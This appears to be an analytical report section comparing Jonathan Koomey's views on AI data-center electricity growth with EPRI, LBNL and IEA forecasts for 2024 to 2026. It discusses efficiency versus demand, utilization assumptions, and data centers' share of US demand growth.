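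Revenue would have to grow about 55% a year to close that gap by 2030, which is much slower than either company has been growing. Google, Meta and others also earn money from AI, often through products such as search and advertising, so these two companies do not have to cover the whole cost. But AI companies have expenses besides data centers, and LBNL assumes servers are less busy than Epoch AI assumes, which raises the cost per TWh. The forecast growth is financially possible, but investors are betting on several more years of very fast sales growth.

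Paying demand has grown massively, which Koomey doubted could happen, and Anthropic's profit shows that at least one leading developer can cover its costs for a quarter. Kann has also been right so far about the near term. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes demand for AI chips as still exceeding supply in November 2026. Chip demand is weaker evidence than revenue, though, because AI companies can buy chips with investors' money before they have customers.

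Businesses have kept buying AI even though it still makes errors. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Koomey's view has shifted somewhat. In August he said that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, were driving up demand, and he labelled insufficient returns on investment a "maybe". He still thinks the usual forecasts are at the high end of the plausible range and that planners should consider scenarios in which AI's electricity use falls.

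### Whether efficiency or demand has grown faster

Roodman and Bye (2026), in the Epoch AI article *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a PhD-level science test for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

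These figures are prices, so they don't directly measure electricity use. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given score falls about 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. Losing that premium lowers the price but saves no energy. Companies can also lower prices by accepting losses. Energy per task has surely fallen too, as Google's measurements of its text prompts indicate, but a 13-fold fall in price doesn't imply an equal fall in energy use.

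Customers also move to better models over time. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of running the most advanced models rises 3- to 18-fold a year, as models grow and do more reasoning before they answer. A company that always uses the best model may therefore spend more on each task even as last year's performance becomes much cheaper. Total electricity use depends on how many customers upgrade and how many stay at the older level of performance.

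Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The same amount of computing power could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work, partly because memory and the links between chips matter as well as raw speed. If computing per unit of energy also rose about 1.3-fold a year, a rate researchers have estimated for leading AI chips, the chips' potential electricity use would still have doubled (2.6 ÷ 1.3). This calculation is rough because it combines estimates from different sets of chips and assumes that new chips are used as heavily as old ones.

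Smith and colleagues likewise found that demand has outweighed hardware efficiency gains in the United States, where data centers' electricity use rose 14% from 2023 to 2024. To establish a Jevons paradox, they would also have to show that electricity use would have been lower if chips had improved less. With less efficient chips, AI might have spread more slowly, or it might have spread almost as fast and used more electricity. National totals don't show which would have happened.

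In *Understanding AI Energy Use*, Koomey and Masanet (2026) accept that demand for AI is growing faster than efficiency. They attribute the growth to the expansion of a new technology, not to energy savings. They are probably right that energy savings alone don't explain it, since electricity is a small share of AI's cost. But their explanation leaves open how much of the expansion came from the broader fall in AI's cost, which was partly due to better chips and algorithms.

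### A model of the longer run

In *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026), Kim, Ahn and two co-authors at KAIST, a university in South Korea, explored how the balance might change by 2050. They added an AI sector to the Global Change Analysis Model, which simulates energy, land use and the economy. Electricity use in the model follows Koomey's equation, and demand grows with national income and falls when the price rises.

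With no improvement in efficiency, US AI data centers would use about 420 TWh in 2030 and 830 TWh in 2050. The researchers also modeled two paths for efficiency. On the rapid path, efficiency doubles about every 2.3 years until 2035, and electricity use stays low unless demand responds very strongly to income. On the slow path, chips improve by about 180% per decade, and demand growth outweighs the efficiency gains at more moderate responses to income. The point at which this happens can shift by decades, depending on whether efficiency improves rapidly and then levels off or improves more slowly for longer.

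In the model, income affected electricity use far more than price did. The central assumption was that a 1% rise in income increases demand for AI by 2.5%. Raising this to 3.5% increased mid-century electricity use by about 150%. Varying the price elasticity from 0.2 to 1.2 changed electricity use by no more than 5% either way.

The small effect of price does not refute Nadella. Kim and colleagues chose the elasticities themselves, drawing partly on studies of internet services and Bitcoin. They also held efficiency fixed when testing the response to price, so the price of AI probably changed little in those runs. The test therefore provides almost no evidence about how people respond when AI becomes 13 times cheaper in a year.

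The model also fits the current boom poorly. Even without efficiency gains, its AI electricity use grows only about 3.5% a year between 2030 and 2050, whereas Anthropic's spending on computing has been quadrupling each year. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the rapid path leads to implausibly low electricity use and treat it as a stress test. Their results are most useful for showing that forecasts to 2050 depend heavily on whether efficiency keeps improving after the first easy gains.

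### Effects on energy use elsewhere

AI could also change how much energy people use outside data centers. Koomey and Masanet distinguish the electricity AI systems consume from the effects of applying AI to energy-related activities and from its wider effects on the economy. AI could help grid operators manage batteries and renewable power, or help building owners waste less heat. It could also make oil and gas cheaper to extract, and self-driving cars might lead people to travel farther and stop using public transit.

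They think these indirect effects may be much larger than the electricity use of AI itself, and that nobody can know in advance whether the long-run total will be an increase or a decrease. They recommend measuring energy use before and after organizations adopt particular AI systems. Such studies could show, for example, whether AI controls reduce a particular building's heating bill. Effects on the whole economy would be much harder to isolate, because current economic models don't represent technological change in enough detail.

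## How his view compares with EPRI, LBNL and IEA forecasts, 2024 to 2026

Koomey rarely makes numerical forecasts, but we can compare his view with detailed forecasts from three organizations. In May 2024 the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit that works with power companies, projected that data centers could use up to 9% of US electricity by 2030. In its highest scenario, they would use 403 TWh, up from about 152 TWh in 2023, according to Energy Central. LBNL published a forecast in December 2024, and the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body in Paris, followed in April 2025. All three released updates in the first half of 2026.

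EPRI starts from planned projects, while LBNL and the IEA start from shipments of servers and chips. *Powering Intelligence 2026* (Wilson, Blanford and colleagues, 2026) combines data on facilities in each state that were operating, under construction or announced with three assumptions about how many would open by 2030. According to EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026), the low scenario assumes that most projects under construction open, along with a quarter of those in advanced planning. The high scenario assumes that every project in both groups opens, along with 30% of those in early planning.

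| Forecast | Method | US forecast | World forecast for 2030 | Change from previous forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPRI, May 2024 | Four growth scenarios | Up to 403 TWh in 2030 (9%) | None | n/a |
| EPRI, February 2026 | Planned projects | 380 to 790 TWh in 2030 (9 to 17%) | None | About 60% higher, by EPRI's account |
| LBNL, December 2024 | Equipment shipments | 6.7 to 12.0% of electricity in 2028 | None | n/a |
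| LBNL, June 2026 | Equipment shipments | 649 TWh in 2030 (range 521 to 843), or 11.8% (9.5 to 15.3%) | None | 2028 figure, now 464 TWh, is in the middle of the old range |
| IEA, April 2025 | Equipment shipments | About 430 TWh in 2030 | More than double the 2024 level | n/a |
| IEA, April 2026 | Equipment shipments | 426 TWh in 2030 | 945 TWh (range 833 to 1,008) | Central forecast almost unchanged |

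EPRI's lowest scenario for 2030 is now almost as high as the highest one it published in 2024. EPRI attributes the increase to a surge in announced projects and construction over 18 months. Its figures include cryptocurrency mining, which LBNL leaves out.

EPRI's and LBNL's percentages are hard to compare because they are shares of different national totals. EPRI's figures imply that everything except data centers will use around 3,850 TWh in 2030. LBNL took its national total from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), and that total leaves about 4,800 TWh for everything else. LBNL's 649 TWh for data centers is 11.8% of its own national total but would be about 14% of EPRI's. EPRI's medium scenario of 13% works out to roughly 575 TWh, somewhat below LBNL's central figure.

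### How LBNL builds its forecast

For LBNL's bottom-up model, Smith and colleagues work out from market-research firms' shipment data how many servers will be running each year, then estimate the average power of each type:

average power = (working power × utilization) + (idle power × (1 − utilization))

A server's utilization is the computing it does over the year as a share of the most it could do. Suppose an AI server draws 8 kW when working and 2 kW when idle. A server that trains models and is 80% utilized averages 6.8 kW. One that answers users' requests and is 20% utilized averages 3.2 kW, half of which comes from the time it spends idle. LBNL uses these two utilization rates for 2030. In 2024 it had assumed 40% for servers that answer users, but industry experts said the true figure was probably much lower, because companies need enough machines for their busiest hours. The model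 then adds the power used by storage and networking equipment and multiplies the total by PUE.

Smith and colleagues changed a few assumptions at a time to see how much each mattered:

| Scenario | US data centers in 2030 (TWh) |
|---|---|
| Central forecast | 649 |
| 15% fewer AI chips | 578 |
| 15% more custom AI chips | 664 |
| AI servers last four years instead of five | 590 |
| AI servers draw more when idle, and those answering users are busier | 782 |
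| All low assumptions together | 521 |
| All high assumptions together | 843 |

The largest single change involves no extra servers. If the server in the example drew 3 kW when idle and ran at 30% utilization, its average power would rise from 3.2 to 4.5 kW. Smith and colleagues found almost no data on how busy these machines are. Much of the range therefore comes from not knowing how companies run their equipment.

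A forecast in terawatt-hours also gives little indication of how much grid capacity data centers will need. Data centers that use 649 TWh a year draw 74 GW on average. LBNL assumes that data centers use about half the capacity of their grid connections, so they would need connections totaling 148 GW.

Smith and colleagues deliberately left out technological breakthroughs, market shifts, and changes in supply chains, regulation or grid power. LBNL's range of 521 to 843 TWh shows how much projected electricity use depends on a few technical assumptions if current trends continue. It doesn't test Koomey's argument, because he thinks the omitted factors are the main reasons the future is so uncertain. A financial slump could push electricity use below the range, and a faster spread of AI could push it above.

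Koomey worked on LBNL's 2024 report but not on its 2026 update. On the Catalyst podcast, he complained that forecasters usually treat Nvidia's business plan as their growth forecast. That is partly true of LBNL. Its data suppliers also consult server makers, chip factories and memory producers, but chip orders extend only six months to two years ahead. From about 2028, LBNL's forecast depends on what analysts think companies will buy.

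### Why the IEA's forecast is lower

The IEA's model resembles LBNL's and uses server lifetimes, power and utilization from LBNL's 2024 report. In the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, Spencer and Singh (2026) estimate that US data centers used 183 TWh in 2024 and 224 TWh in 2025, close to LBNL's estimates of 192 and about 234 TWh. But LBNL's central forecast for 2030 is 223 TWh higher than the IEA's.

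Part of the gap comes from cooling and power losses. LBNL's average PUE for US data centers in 2030 is 1.36, and the IEA's is 1.23. Dividing each forecast by its PUE leaves 477 TWh for LBNL's computing equipment and 345 TWh for the IEA's. The difference in PUE accounts for roughly a quarter of the gap, and the rest comes from how much electricity each forecast expects the equipment to use. Smith and colleagues point to different assumptions about shipments. LBNL also assumes that all of the world's custom AI chips go to the United States, because it has no data on how many go elsewhere. That probably makes its forecast somewhat too high.

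The IEA also gives more weight to shortages. Spencer and Singh report that buyers wait two to three years for transformers and about five for gas turbines. They expect a shortage of the memory used in AI chips to last until at least late 2027. The highest case in the IEA's 2025 report had world data center electricity use tripling by 2030, but the highest case in the 2026 update reaches only about 2.4 times the 2024 level. This revision supports Koomey's earlier argument that physical constraints would hold back growth.

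He has criticized the IEA's work, however. In the 2025 interview with Latitude Media, he said that outsiders couldn't reproduce its projections because it didn't release its data or calculations in any explicit form, and he contrasted this with LBNL's 2024 report. He also noted that the IEA published two estimates of the world's data center electricity use in 2022, one in January 2024 and one in October 2024, and that the January estimate was 50% higher. Such a large difference between estimates for a past year is a reason to be cautious about forecasts for 2030.

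The IEA's 2026 report partly addresses his criticism. In it, Spencer and Singh give the main equations, name their data sources and publish tables by region. An outsider would still need shipment data from commercial suppliers to rerun the model, but the same is true of LBNL's model.

The IEA lists Koomey among the report's peer reviewers, along with EPRI's Tom Wilson and staff from Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Reviewers comment on drafts and don't necessarily agree with the final report. But the overlap makes these forecasts less independent than they appear. For instance, if the utilization figures in LBNL's 2024 report were wrong, the IEA's estimates would probably be wrong too.

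### Whether electricity use will only double

Koomey expects at most one more doubling by 2030 ("probably that's about it," he told Kann in March 2025). The resulting total depends on the starting year. Doubling LBNL's 192 TWh for 2024 gives 384 TWh, and doubling its projected 234 TWh for 2025 gives 468 TWh.

Both figures are below LBNL's range for 2030 but inside EPRI's, though 384 TWh is only just inside. Smith and colleagues give EPRI's range as roughly 390 to 800 TWh, which would exclude 384 TWh. The IEA's central forecast of 426 TWh falls between the two figures. The research firm Rhodium Group also expected use to nearly double between 2024 and 2030 in a middle estimate from September 2025. Koomey's guess for 2030 was therefore quite ordinary, and looks low only when compared with LBNL's newer forecast.

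Koomey expressed the doubling as a share of US electricity, from about 5% to 10%. The 10% figure is within LBNL's range of 9.5 to 15.3%, but only because LBNL's national total grows so fast. Koomey suggested that total US electricity use might grow 3% a year. At that rate, 10% in 2030 would be about 485 TWh, which is again below LBNL's range in TWh.

Doubling by 2030 requires growth of 15% a year for five years, but LBNL and the IEA both estimate that US growth in 2025 was about 22%. LBNL expects 29% in 2026, which would bring the total to around 302 TWh. Growth would then have to slow to about 12% a year for the total to be 468 TWh in 2030, or to 6% for it to be 384 TWh. The shortages that the IEA describes could slow growth that much, but LBNL's shipment data don't show a slowdown.

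The IEA disagrees with Koomey's view that electricity use will level out after the doubling. In its central forecast, world use grows about 14% a year before 2030 and 5% a year from 2030 to 2035. Even in its "Headwinds" case, where AI spreads more slowly and investment falls, world use grows 2.5% a year after 2030. Spencer and Singh think growth after 2030 could be higher than in their central forecast as shortages ease. They call their figures for 2035 exploratory, so the forecasts are weak evidence against him, but none of their cases includes the decline he wants planners to consider.

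### How much of national growth comes from data centers

In their 2025 report, Koomey and his co-authors made a bounding estimate that data centers would account for 25% of the growth in US electricity demand from 2020 to 2030. (His blog summary gives the figure as 25% of demand, which would be a far larger claim.) Smith and colleagues put the share at 33% for 2024 to 2030. The different periods explain little of the gap, because LBNL's forecast, combined with rough figures for 2020, also implies about a third for the whole decade.

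Growth in other uses of electricity affects data centers' share much more. LBNL's 33% comes from dividing 457 TWh of data center growth by 1,383 TWh of total growth. The other 926 TWh comes from NERC's forecasts and implies that homes, factories and all other users would use 24% more electricity in 2030 than in 2024. If their use grew only 1% a year, data centers would account for about two-thirds of total growth. EPRI expects total use to grow between 2% and 3.6% a year. If those rates apply from 2024 to 2030, data centers would account for roughly 40% of the growth in its low scenario and about two-thirds in its high one. Koomey's upper limit of 25% now looks too low.

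Recent national data are consistent with this. In a blog post published with *My keynote address for the Ohio Manufacturers' Association*, Koomey (2026) reported that US electricity use grew 2.1% in 2024 and 2.4% in 2025, after no growth from 2018 to 2023. That is roughly 84 TWh in 2024 and 98 TWh in 2025. LBNL estimates that data centers added about 24 TWh in 2024 and 42 TWh in 2025, or 28% and 43% of the growth. The share appears to be rising, though the 2025 figure is partly a projection.

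Koomey is right that growth of 2.4% is not explosive, and it is well below the 5% a year that LBNL's national total for 2030 implies. The US Energy Information Administration expected growth of only 1% in 2026 and 3% in 2027, according to the blog post *EIA Forecast Growth in Fossil Fuel Electricity Generation due to Data Centers* (2026). Growth of 1% would be about 42 TWh, but LBNL expects data centers alone to add 68 TWh in 2026. Both forecasts can be right only if other uses fall, or if many data centers generate their own power and the national figure leaves it out. Otherwise, the full-year data for 2026 should help show which forecast is wrong.

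National figures also hide large regional differences. Koomey finds that electricity demand is growing in parts of Virginia, Texas, Georgia, California and Ohio, and not in many other states. Of four large utility areas in Ohio, demand has grown significantly in recent years only in AEP Ohio's. But EPRI expects the growth to spread as developers look for power and land. Data centers already use more than 25% of Virginia's electricity. EPRI projects that by 2030 their share could reach 41 to 59% there and exceed 20% in up to seven more states, including Iowa, Arizona and Nevada. A utility in one of these states can face a serious shortage while national demand grows slowly.

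### Koomey's position in 2026

In March 2026 Koomey and four co-authors published a guide for regulators with GridLab, an energy policy nonprofit. Koomey (2026), in *New report out today*, summarized the guide's advice that regulators should check the assumptions behind any forecast of explosive growth in their region, because projections of data center demand are highly uncertain. He also noted that data centers used only about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. The US share is roughly three times as high, so American utilities can take little reassurance from the world figure.

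Koomey went further in his August talk in Ohio, where he said conventional forecasts were likely to be at the high end of the range. He didn't say which forecasts he meant, though he had just shown the audience LBNL's. He also said that nobody knows what AI's electricity use will be "even a few years hence," a stronger claim than he made in 2025, when he still trusted planned projects as a short-term guide.

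His main reason was that these forecasts assume AI will keep improving as companies build bigger models and train them on more data. He doubts this, partly because developers have already used most of the good data. His other reasons included long waits for power equipment, the loss of local subsidies, state and local rules, and possibly poor financial returns. Spencer and Singh give some support on local opposition, citing a count of 20 US projects, worth $98 billion, that communities or officials blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. Some of these may have moved elsewhere.

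Koomey also expects savings from running more AI on people's own devices, which would lower data centers' electricity use partly by moving it to homes and offices. In E&E News's *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*, EPRI's Wilson said a much more efficient server would have to spread very quickly to make much difference through 2028. Better software can take effect sooner because it can run on existing servers.

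AI agents, which are also on Koomey's list, increase electricity demand instead. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) estimates that agents, video generation and models that reason at length can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than simple text. If people switch to these uses quickly, demand could grow faster than the efficiency gains Koomey expects.

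Koomey's two main claims in Ohio are also hard to reconcile, because if nobody can assign reliable probabilities to future electricity use, it is hard to say that the usual forecasts are probably too high. Past exaggeration gives some reason to think they are, but LBNL's 2016 report forecast too low, and EPRI has since raised its forecast sharply. Koomey offered no range of his own in the talk, so the 2025 remark about doubling remains the closest thing to a forecast that we can check.
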